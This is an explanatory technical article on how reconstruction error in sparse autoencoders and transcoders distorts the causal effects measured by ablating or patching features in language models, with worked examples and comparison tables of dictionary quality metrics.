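# Reconstruction error in sparse dictionaries and the causal conclusions drawn by patching through them

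## Sparse dictionaries, reconstruction error and patching

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a neural network. It takes the long list of numbers that a network holds at some point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions. Ideally, a person can name what each direction represents, such as French text or a plural noun. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these directions for causal experiments. They switch a direction off, or copy its strength from another input, and see whether the output changes.

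The rewriting always leaves a reconstruction error, which the network also uses in its computation. An experiment on the named directions therefore covers only part of the network's state. Depending on how the experimenter handles the error, the measured effect can be too large, too small, or attributed to the wrong component.

### Activations and neurons

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. An activation, x, is the vector at one layer and one token position, taken from the residual stream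 or from the output of the attention part or the MLP. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this literature, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Reading x one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more concepts than that has to let their directions overlap, so a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. The overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Shi and colleagues caution that neurons also look polysemantic when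 perpendicular directions don't line up with the neuron axes, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. In both cases, the search is for directions in the space, and there may be more of them than dimensions.

### How a dictionary splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from unlabeled activations. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer. The first half, the encoder, turns x into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the outcome as

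x = x̂ + e = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + e

Here vᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, and b is a constant offset. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The approximation x̂ is the reconstruction, and e = x − x̂ is the error term. The equation holds exactly for any dictionary because e is defined as the difference between x and x̂. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activation, or 32,768 directions for 512 numbers.

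The standard training loss, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, has two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths, weighted by λ. Training keeps every direction at length one because it could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

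This loss guarantees an error. Suppose the SAE reconstructs an activation perfectly, and we then lower one active strength by a small amount δ. The squared error rises from zero to δ², while the penalty falls by λδ. For small enough δ, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so a perfect reconstruction never minimizes the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case, a dictionary with one feature whose true strength is 1, trained with λ = 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2. The dictionary recovers half the true strength, and the other half goes into the error term. They call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage".

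Later designs remove most of the shrinkage, but their reconstructions still have error. The gated SAE from the same paper applies the penalty only to the decision whether a feature is active, not to the estimate of its strength. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, penalize the number of active features instead of their summed strength. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of open dictionaries for seven Qwen models, keeps only the 50 or 100 largest strengths on each token and zeroes the rest. This limit causes error for a geometric reason. Any 50 directions span only a 50-dimensional slice of Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space. Even all the possible slices together fill none of that space's volume, so a real activation will almost never lie exactly on one.

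A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different training target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. The transcoder's error term is the MLP's true output minus the predicted output.

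Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) built a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that covers the whole network. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for any one MLP output therefore sums contributions from features at many layers, and every layer and token position has its own error term.

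### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means setting it to zero, or to its average value, to see what depends on it. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which ablating a single neuron that responds to French text raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

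Activation patching replaces the component's value with the value it takes on a different input. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with subject-verb agreement. The clean input is "The teacher" and the patch input is "The teachers". The output measure is the difference between two log-probabilities for the next word:

m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x)

In this formula, and in the one below, x stands for the input text. The experimenter runs the network on "The teachers" and records the component's value, a_patch. Then comes a run on "The teacher" with that value written over the component's own, and with everything after it recomputed. The change in m is the indirect effect:

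IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter forces on the network. In a hypothetical example, if m is −2 on the clean run and −0.5 after the patch, the indirect effect is 1.5, and the odds of "are" against "is" have been multiplied by about 4.5. That would be good evidence that the component carries grammatical number. When only one input is available, the ablation version sets a to zero and subtracts in the same way.

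For a neuron, this is the whole procedure. A feature needs another step because the network holds x, not fᵢ, so the experimenter has to turn the edited features back into an activation before the later layers can run. One way is to splice in the edited reconstruction in place of x, which deletes the error term e. The other is to add only the change, giving x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)vᵢ, where fᵢ′ is the new strength. This intervention is error-preserving because it leaves e in place. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this with transcoders, decoding the difference between new and old strengths and adding it to the MLP's output.

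Neither choice solves the problem that the experimenter edits only features, while the network computes with features plus error. Splicing changes both the chosen feature and the whole of e. Adding only the change leaves e at its clean value, which may carry some of the information under test. Even patching every feature from "The teachers" into the run on "The teacher" would give the later layers the plural reconstruction plus the singular error, an activation the network produces on neither input. Some methods therefore include the error as a separate node in the circuit. How much the error matters depends on how large it is and on what the later layers do with it.

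### How large the error is

The same few measures appear in every paper on the subject. In the formulas below, x is again the activation, E is an average over tokens, and CE(·) is the network's prediction loss when the vector in brackets replaces the activation.

- L0 = E‖f(x)‖₀, the average number of features active on a token.
- Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean.
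- Splice cost = CE(x̂) − CE(x), the rise in loss from running on the reconstruction.
- Loss recovered = 1 − [CE(x̂) − CE(x)] / [CE(0) − CE(x)], the same cost on a scale where zeroing the activation scores 0% and leaving it alone scores 100%.
- KL divergence = Σₜ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)], summed over possible next tokens t, where P is the original network's distribution and Q the distribution after the change.

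If a network's loss is 3.0 with the original activation, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activation set to zero (invented numbers again), the loss recovered is 97%, which sounds better than an increase in loss of 0.2. Some papers, including *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), put KL divergence on the same scale from 0% to 100%.

Marks and colleagues (2024) reported that error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in their Pythia-70M dictionaries, which they called relatively significant. The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained had a normalized error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer research model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 features active per token. The best figures for the open dictionaries now in use are in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*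 (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which ran five public suites on the same Wikipedia text.

| Suite | Network | Features active per token | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 20–62 | 5–26% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 35–127 | 12–29% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 32 | 15–18% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B | 50 or 100 | 21–33% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 29–35 | 32–42% |

The error falls slowly as features are added. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 24.5% with 42 features active and 20.6% with about twice as many. A dictionary four times as wide had an error of 17.7% with 74 features active.

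These percentages are sensitive to a few tokens, often the first in a sequence, whose activations are vastly larger than all the others and can dominate both the numerator and the denominator of FVU. The Qwen Team dropped such activations from training, so the Qwen-Scope row leaves out the roughly 0.8% of tokens that have them. When Delisle and Tan included them, the FVU of one layer-7 dictionary rose from 24% to 102%, which is worse than guessing the mean, while that of a layer-18 dictionary fell from 28% to 15%. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) similarly found that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. With those tokens excluded, its SAEs recovered more than 70% of the activations' squared length at every layer of every model. This measure is more lenient than FVU because it also counts reproducing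 the mean.

A very low FVU can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside it. The same correction raises Gemma Scope 2's FVU from 5–26% to 11–36%. For these open suites, a fair working estimate is that the features miss between 10% and a little over 40% of the variance across ordinary tokens.

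Even when measured well, the share of variance a dictionary captures does not show how much the network depends on the missing part. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU across the three places in a layer where they trained SAEs, yet splicing in reconstructions consistently raised the loss more at the residual stream than at an attention or MLP output. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, while any one MLP's output is a small part of its contents. A 20% error in the residual stream is therefore not equivalent to a 20% error in an MLP output, so the CLT figures, which concern MLP outputs, are not directly comparable with those in the table, most of which come from the residual stream.

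## How the error term biases an ablation or a patch

Replacing an activation with its edited reconstruction removes the error term along with the feature, and the later layers respond to both changes. The choice of baseline run determines how much of the response to the missing error is counted in the feature's measured effect.

### Three comparisons for one ablation

Let F(·) be the output measure that the later layers produce when the vector in brackets replaces the activation. It might be the loss, or the difference between the logits of two words (a logit is the score a network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). Let d = fᵢvᵢ be the contribution of the feature under test. The experimenter can compare runs in three ways:

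- Mixed: F(x̂ − d) − F(x). The edited run uses the reconstruction, and the baseline is the original network.
- Spliced: F(x̂ − d) − F(x̂). Both runs use the reconstruction.
- Error-preserving: F(x − d) − F(x). The experimenter subtracts the feature's contribution from the real activation, and the baseline is the original network.

Adding and subtracting F(x̂) splits the mixed effect into two parts:

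F(x̂ − d) − F(x) = [F(x̂) − F(x)] + [F(x̂ − d) − F(x̂)]

The left bracket is the change in F from splicing alone, and the right bracket is the spliced effect. On a given input, the change from splicing is the same for every feature in the dictionary, so a mixed comparison makes even the thousands of inactive features appear to have an effect. It can also rank features in the wrong order of effect size. Suppose splicing alone lowers a logit difference by 1.5, and two features have spliced effects of −0.2 and +0.5 (invented numbers). Their mixed effects are −1.7 and −1.0, so the weaker feature looks stronger.

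Reconstruction error is easy to subtract when it shifts every feature's measured effect by the same amount. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroes a feature inside an image classifier, decodes the remaining features and runs the later layers on the result. It also runs the images through an unedited reconstruction and through one with a random feature suppressed. Subtracting the unedited run from the ablated run gives the spliced effect, which is the feature's effect measured within the reconstruction. Subtracting the random-feature run instead gives the difference between two spliced effects, and the shared error cancels there too.

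This works for any measure that gives one number per run, but not for a KL divergence between two runs. The divergence from the original network to the spliced network, plus the divergence from the spliced network to the edited one, does not equal the divergence from the original to the edited one.

Several 2026 studies avoid the splice cost by keeping the error. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, worked on image encoders and wanted to see what each feature adds to a picture. They rejected decoding the edited features directly, because reconstruction error would mix with the intended change. They add only the change due to the edited feature, which in the notation used here is

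x′ = x + (γ − 1) fᵢvᵢ

Setting γ = 0 ablates the feature, and γ = 2 doubles it. At γ = 1 the formula returns the original activation exactly, so the measured effect is zero. A mixed comparison at γ = 1 instead measures the effect of splicing in the reconstruction, even though the feature is unchanged.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, splices in the unedited reconstruction to check how well the dictionary reproduces the model's behavior, but uses error-preserving edits to test what the features do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise subtracts the contributions of chosen features from the residual stream, and compares the result with subtracting the same number of random features.

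### Where the bias comes from

A Taylor expansion around the real activation shows what the error contributes. Let g be the gradient of F at x, meaning the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the activation, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those sensitivities change as the activation moves. Since x̂ = x − e, the splice cost is

F(x − e) − F(x) ≈ −g·e + ½ eᵀHe

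The leading term, −g·e, is the first-order bias of a mixed comparison. It depends on how far the error points in a direction the output is sensitive to, and it can be positive or negative. When the ablated feature raised the output, deleting the error exaggerates the ablation's effect if the error also raised the output, and hides some or all of that effect if the error lowered it.

The error is usually much larger than the feature under test. For example, if a dictionary has 50 active features, assumed perpendicular for simplicity, and an FVU of 20%, the average feature accounts for 1.6% of the variance and the error for about 12 times as much. If only one of the two runs being compared includes the error, most of the measured difference can therefore come from replacing the activation with its reconstruction, even when the dictionary scores well.

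The spliced comparison removes the first-order term but leaves an interaction. Subtracting the error-preserving effect from the spliced effect gives

F(x − e − d) − F(x − e) − F(x − d) + F(x) ≈ eᵀHd

The term eᵀHd measures how much deleting the error changes the network's sensitivity to the feature. It is zero if the dictionary has no error, if the later layers are affine over the region that contains all four activations, or if the error and the feature feed separate computations whose results add. In these cases the spliced and error-preserving comparisons agree.

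Deleting the reconstruction error can change how a transformer processes the remaining features. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. If the error holds 20% of the activation's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, deleting it leaves a vector 89% as long, and the rescaling then makes every remaining feature about 12% stronger. Attention and the MLPs are also nonlinear, so deleting the error can change which tokens a layer attends to or whether a neuron activates.

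*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) kept the error in every intervention, including ablation to zero, ablation to an average, and steering (adding a multiple of a feature's direction). With the error in place, the first-order effect of ablating a feature to zero is −g·d, which takes one backward pass to compute. Across four pairs of networks and SAEs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, this estimate had the same sign as the real ablation effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect. That is good evidence that the first-order approximation works for one feature at a time, but not that it works for e, which moves the activation much further.

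### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an activation with two entries, x = (3, 1), in a network that stores one concept along each axis. The dictionary has a single feature, with direction (1, 0), and gives it a strength of 2.5 instead of the true 3. The reconstruction is x̂ = (2.5, 0). The error, e = (0.5, 1), contains the missing 0.5 of the horizontal concept and all of the vertical one. The rest of the network is a single neuron:

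F(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

The original output is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. Splicing in the reconstruction changes it to 2.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.0, a drop of 1.5.

Ablating the feature inside the reconstruction leaves (0, 0), so the sum is −0.5, which the neuron clips to 0. The mixed effect is 0 − 3.5 = −3.5, and the spliced effect is 0 − 2.0 = −2.0. For the error-preserving effect, we subtract (2.5, 0) from the real activation, which leaves (0.5, 1). The neuron then outputs 1.0, so the effect is 1.0 − 3.5 = −2.5.

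We know the true effect in this toy network. Removing the horizontal concept completely leaves (0, 1), with an output of 0.5, so the true effect is −3.0. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the neuron's threshold raised from 0.5 to 2.5.

| Comparison | Edited activation | Baseline activation | Effect, threshold 0.5 | Effect, threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | −3.5 | −1.5 |
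| Spliced | (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Error-preserving | (0.5, 1) | (3, 1) | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Removing the concept itself | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | −3.0 | −1.5 |

At the lower threshold, all three comparisons give the wrong effect. The mixed effect is too large because it includes the loss of the vertical concept. The error-preserving effect is 0.5 too small because the part of the horizontal concept that the dictionary did not measure stays in the activation. The spliced effect is smaller by a further 0.5, entirely because of clipping. If the neuron could output −0.5, the spliced effect would be −2.5, the same as the error-preserving effect. The formula eᵀHd does not capture this gap, because the neuron's second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kink. The exact four-term difference, 0 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 3.5, equals the full 0.5.

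Raising the threshold to 2.5 distorts the result more. The original output is now 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, but the reconstruction gives 2.5 + 0 − 2.5 = 0. Splicing has switched the neuron off before the ablation, so the spliced effect of ablating the feature is zero. An experimenter would conclude that the feature plays no part in the output, when the output depends on it entirely. The error-preserving comparison gives the true effect of −1.5.

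The mixed comparison also gives −1.5 here, but only by coincidence. All of it comes from splicing in the reconstruction, so an inactive feature would have received the same score.

### Patching between two inputs

In a patching experiment there are two activations, and each has its own error. Let x_c be the activation on the clean input and x_p the activation on the patch input. The difference between them is

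x_p − x_c = Σᵢ (fᵢᵖ − fᵢᶜ) vᵢ + (e_p − e_c)

Replacing the whole activation transfers both the feature sum and the error, while patching every feature but keeping the clean error transfers only the sum. To first order, the patch's effect therefore falls short of the full swap's by g·(e_p − e_c). Splicing in the reconstruction on both runs doesn't close this gap, because it transfers the same sum and drops both errors.

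A dictionary's FVU is a poor guide to the size of this shortfall, because it compares the error with the variation across all kinds of text, whereas the two prompts in a patching experiment often differ by a single word. Suppose each activation has a squared length of 100, each error has a squared length of 20, and the squared distance between the activations is 60. If the two errors are identical, the features carry the whole difference. If the errors are the same size but perpendicular to each other, the squared distance between them is 40, two thirds of that between the activations. The relevant measure is the ratio ‖e_p − e_c‖² / ‖x_p − x_c‖², computed on the prompts in the experiment.

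The error carries this kind of information in practice. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up from an AI Safety Camp project, studied Gemma 2 2B on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". When the researchers patched in only the residual-stream error terms from the sentence with the other grammatical number, the output moved toward the other verb form. An unfamiliar activation could explain why ablating an error harms a network, but it explains this shift less well, because there is no particular reason it would favor the verb form that matches the other sentence.

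Reconstruction can also lose factual knowledge, which patching features then can't transfer. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, patched features between prompts about cities, trying to change the country the network assigned to a city without changing the continent. They also ran the network on unedited reconstructions. At layer 1, one SAE preserved 95% of the network's knowledge of the cities, another preserved about half, and another preserved almost none.

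Reconstruction error is only part of the problem there, though, because the SAE features evidently also mixed country with continent. The best SAE scored 73% at changing one fact while preserving the other. Raw neurons scored 71% despite having no reconstruction error, and directions trained specifically for the task reached 94%.

A full swap, which replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, is a good benchmark for these experiments. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used it on a task where a network predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. The method edits the original activation by removing and adding at most k features, chosen to bring it as close as possible to the activation from the other prompt. It then measures how often the network makes the same prediction as it does after a full swap. The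 results were worse when the edits started from reconstructions instead of real activations.

Keeping the clean error can also cause problems, because it may be inconsistent with the features an experimenter has just changed. This is easiest to see in a TopK dictionary, such as Qwen-Scope's, which keeps only the k strongest features on each token. Suppose k = 1, the two features lie along the axes, and an activation moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), a distance of 0.014. The reconstruction jumps from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), and the error jumps from (0, 0.99) to (0.99, 0). Adding the old error to the new reconstruction gives (0, 1.99), which is 1.4 away from the true activation, or about 100 times the distance the activation moved.

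Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public dictionaries for three Pythia models and found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The decoded contributions of the features that switched on or off added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the network's own change in activation. In the real network, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, so a patch that keeps the old error leaves the excess in place.

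Li then tested how this affects predictions of the network's output, using subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. To predict how zeroing or weakening a layer-3 feature would change the logit difference between the two verb forms, Li wrote the predicted feature strengths into layer 4 and kept the old error term there. One method predicted these strengths with a median error of 12% when a feature was zeroed. A cruder method, which assumed that the same features would stay active, had an error of 74%. Yet the more accurate strengths gave worse predictions of the output, which were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the cruder method. Predicting no change would have been off by only 0.237.

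This result comes from one task and one pair of dictionaries, but the mechanism is a concern wherever a TopK dictionary is used. In a dictionary without a fixed limit on active features, the features that switched on or off produced a change only 0.045 times the size of the network's own change. Li's results also suggest letting the network itself carry the edit forward in experiments that span several layers. Translating the predicted change into features at a middle layer and decoding it again gave errors of 88–100% in the feature strengths one layer later, while carrying it through in the residual stream gave an error of 5%.

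### What keeping the error does not repair

An error-preserving ablation subtracts fᵢvᵢ, the dictionary's estimate of a concept's contribution. If the estimate is too low, the rest of the contribution stays in the error and still affects the output, as the missing 0.5 did in the example.

Shrinkage is one reason an ablation can underestimate a feature's effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained dictionaries on a toy network with known concepts, then held the set of active features fixed and refitted their strengths to reduce the error. In an SAE trained with the usual sparsity penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average. Ablating one of its features would therefore remove only about 82% of the refitted contribution. In a TopK SAE, the average strength hardly changed.

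Theory suggests that the loss can be far greater for concepts that share dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example where two such concepts have true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE recovers them as 0.2 and 0. Ablating both features would leave most of the first concept and all of the second in the activation.

A feature can also fail to fire when its concept is present. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these dictionaries, describes a common cause called absorption. A feature for words that start with S might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%, because a more specific feature fires instead. On the missed words, fᵢ = 0, so ablating the feature has no effect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) proposes detecting these failures by estimating the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to the ones that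 activate it. As an invented example, if that probability is 60% and ablation changes the output by −2 whenever the feature fires, the average change over all relevant texts is only −1.2.

In Bal's toy network, some features pointed almost perfectly along a concept's axis but never fired for it. The network had stored two concepts in opposite directions along a single line, and the SAE had learned one feature for that line. Since a feature's strength can't be negative, the feature fired for one concept and stayed at zero for the other. In the better SAE, two of the 22 well-represented concepts had this problem. Ablating their matching features had exactly zero effect, although the network was using the concepts. Bal found one similar case among seven matched features in a public GPT-2 SAE, but that sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

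Some concepts, like the vertical one in the worked example, have no feature in the dictionary, so an experimenter can ablate every feature one by one without ablating these concepts. Keeping the error term keeps them active, so their absence doesn't distort the other measurements, but the experiment can't attribute any effect to them.

The result also depends on which dictionary the experimenter trained. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on the same image-encoder activations from different random starting points and paired each feature with the one closest in direction in another SAE. Li subtracted each feature's exact contribution, so the error stayed in place. A pair passed if the effects of the two ablations differed by at most half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the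 layer and the size of the dictionary.

Features that point the same way can still differ in when they fire and how strongly. Li gives the squared difference between two features' contributions, as a share of the original feature's squared contribution, as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions and equal overall strength, but a ρ of 0.8, the result is 0.4, which is above the 0.25 that corresponds to Li's pass mark. The formula applies at the edited layer, but its predictions of which pairs would pass at the output were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the images Li scored first. Delisle and Tan's work on massive activations supports the same conclusion, since they found that each training run rebuilds an activation's dominant direction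 from a different set of features. An error-preserving ablation measures the effect of subtracting a particular vector, but calling that vector a concept the network uses requires further evidence.

Finally, an edited activation may be one that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why with a geometric argument. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center. Combining patched features with a clean error can cause the same problem, because the two parts come from different inputs.

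How much this matters depends on how the unnatural part affects the later layers. Grant and colleagues call it harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't change what those layers compute, and pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs don't. A pernicious edit can even produce the output the experimenter predicted through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

It is hard to tell from a handful of prompts whether an edit has pushed activations outside their natural range. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the activations they observed. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven activations can differ along at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A larger sample might well have included the direction of the edit.

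## Measuring what inserting the reconstruction does to the model

Before editing any feature, an experimenter can find out how much the later layers depend on the error term by inserting the unedited reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become.

### Running the splice test

The test runs the network twice on text that the dictionary wasn't trained on, once normally and once with the reconstruction substituted for one layer's activations at every token position. The effect of the substitution is the difference in average loss between the two runs.

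Loss is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. If inserting the reconstruction raises the loss by c nats, the model's probability for the actual next token falls by a factor of e^c, as a geometric average. This is a drop of about 10% at 0.1 nats and 63% at 1 nat.

The effect depends on the text and on where the reconstructions are inserted. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs in a model that reads both images and text. Inserting reconstructions only at the image tokens slightly lowered the model's accuracy on questions about pictures. Inserting them at every token lowered accuracy nearly to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. According to the paper, this is probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions, while the test used harder multiple-choice questions.

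Splicing at several layers at once raises the model's loss far more than splicing at one. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted Llama Scope dictionaries into Llama 3.1 8B. The loss was 3.55 nats with three dictionaries in place and 7.83 with seven, which means the probability of the correct token was about 70 times lower with seven. Each later dictionary receives an activation that the earlier ones have distorted, so the loss increases measured at single layers don't predict the total. An experiment that splices at seven layers therefore needs the loss increase measured with all seven dictionaries in place.

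### Why loss recovered flatters a dictionary

Many papers report loss recovered instead of the splice cost. Suppose a network's loss is 2 nats normally, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with the activation set to zero (invented numbers). The loss recovered is

1 − (3 − 2)/(13 − 2) = 91%

The typical probability of the correct token has dropped from 13.5% to 5%, which is a larger defect than the high score would lead a reader to expect. The score is high because its denominator is very large. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a network erases everything the earlier layers computed at those positions, and the predictions that follow can be as bad as random guessing. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 possible tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

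*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports both numbers for the same public dictionaries. In the table, "ReLU" marks SAEs trained with the standard penalty on summed strengths, and the last column converts the increase in loss from splicing into a fall in probability.

| Dictionary | Features active per token | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered | Fall in probability of the correct token |
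|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 6, Joseph Bloom's ReLU SAE | 51 | 0.142 | 98.6% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6, OpenAI's TopK SAE | 32 | 0.114 | 98.9% | 11% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8, ReLU SAE, 16,384 features | 501 | 0.114 | 98.5% | 11% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8, TopK SAE, 4,096 features | 160 | 0.125 | 98.3% | 12% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8, ReLU SAE, 4,096 features | 122 | 0.404 | 94.5% | 33% |

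Splicing in the last dictionary's reconstruction reduces the correct token's probability by a third, yet the dictionary still scores 94.5%. The second and third dictionaries increase the loss by the same amount but have different scores, because zeroing the activations raises loss by about 10 nats in GPT-2 and about 7.5 in Pythia-160M. Bloom's SAE scores higher than the third dictionary even though it increases the loss more.

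Differences in the denominator also make loss recovered misleading for comparing parts of one network. Zeroing a single MLP output often does little harm, because the rest of the residual stream is left intact. If zeroing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats and splicing in the reconstruction raises it by 0.02, the loss recovered is only 80%, even though 0.02 nats is a far smaller increase than any in the table.

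Putting KL divergence on the same scale doesn't help, because the denominator is again the effect of zeroing the activations. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) shows this in its formula for SAEBench's KL score.

### Other ways to state the damage

The scores can diverge widely. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

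Gao and colleagues prefer this second measure, equivalent training compute. It requires a scaling curve, which relates loss to compute for a family of similar networks. Suppose the curve is L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b), where C is compute and L∞ is a floor that no amount of training removes. If splicing raises the loss from L to L + s, the spliced network matches one trained with this share of the original compute:

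[(L − L∞) / (L + s − L∞)]^(1/b)

With illustrative values of L = 2, L∞ = 1.5 and b = 0.15, a splice that raises the loss by 0.2 nats leaves the equivalent of 11% of the compute, and one that raises it by 1 nat leaves less than 0.1%. The same increase in loss reduces the equivalent compute by a larger fraction for a stronger network, because its loss is closer to the floor. This measure is hard to use in practice because most people who test a dictionary have no scaling curve for the network it came from.

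Benchmark accuracy is easier to interpret, though noisier. Chen and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with and without an SAE inserted. They used MMLU, an exam with four options per question, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Network | MMLU, original | MMLU, with SAE | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
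| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% |

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the smallest model lost about a fifth of its score above chance. The largest lost only 1.2 points on MMLU but 4.3 on HellaSwag, more than either smaller model. Either benchmark alone would give the wrong idea of how splicing damage changes with model size.

KL divergence catches changes that the loss misses, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Say a network gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing in the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities. The loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. An experimenter who compares the probabilities of two of these tokens would notice the swap.

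Loss and KL can move in opposite directions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary whose reconstructions lower the next-token loss when spliced into the network, but the spliced network's KL divergence from the original is about four and a half times that of a TopK SAE. The paper explains that the reconstruction drops parts of the activation that don't help prediction, and argues that the higher KL is therefore not a sign of a degraded reconstruction. This may be good for prediction, but it is a reason for caution in causal experiments, because the spliced network behaves less like the network under study even though it performs the task better.

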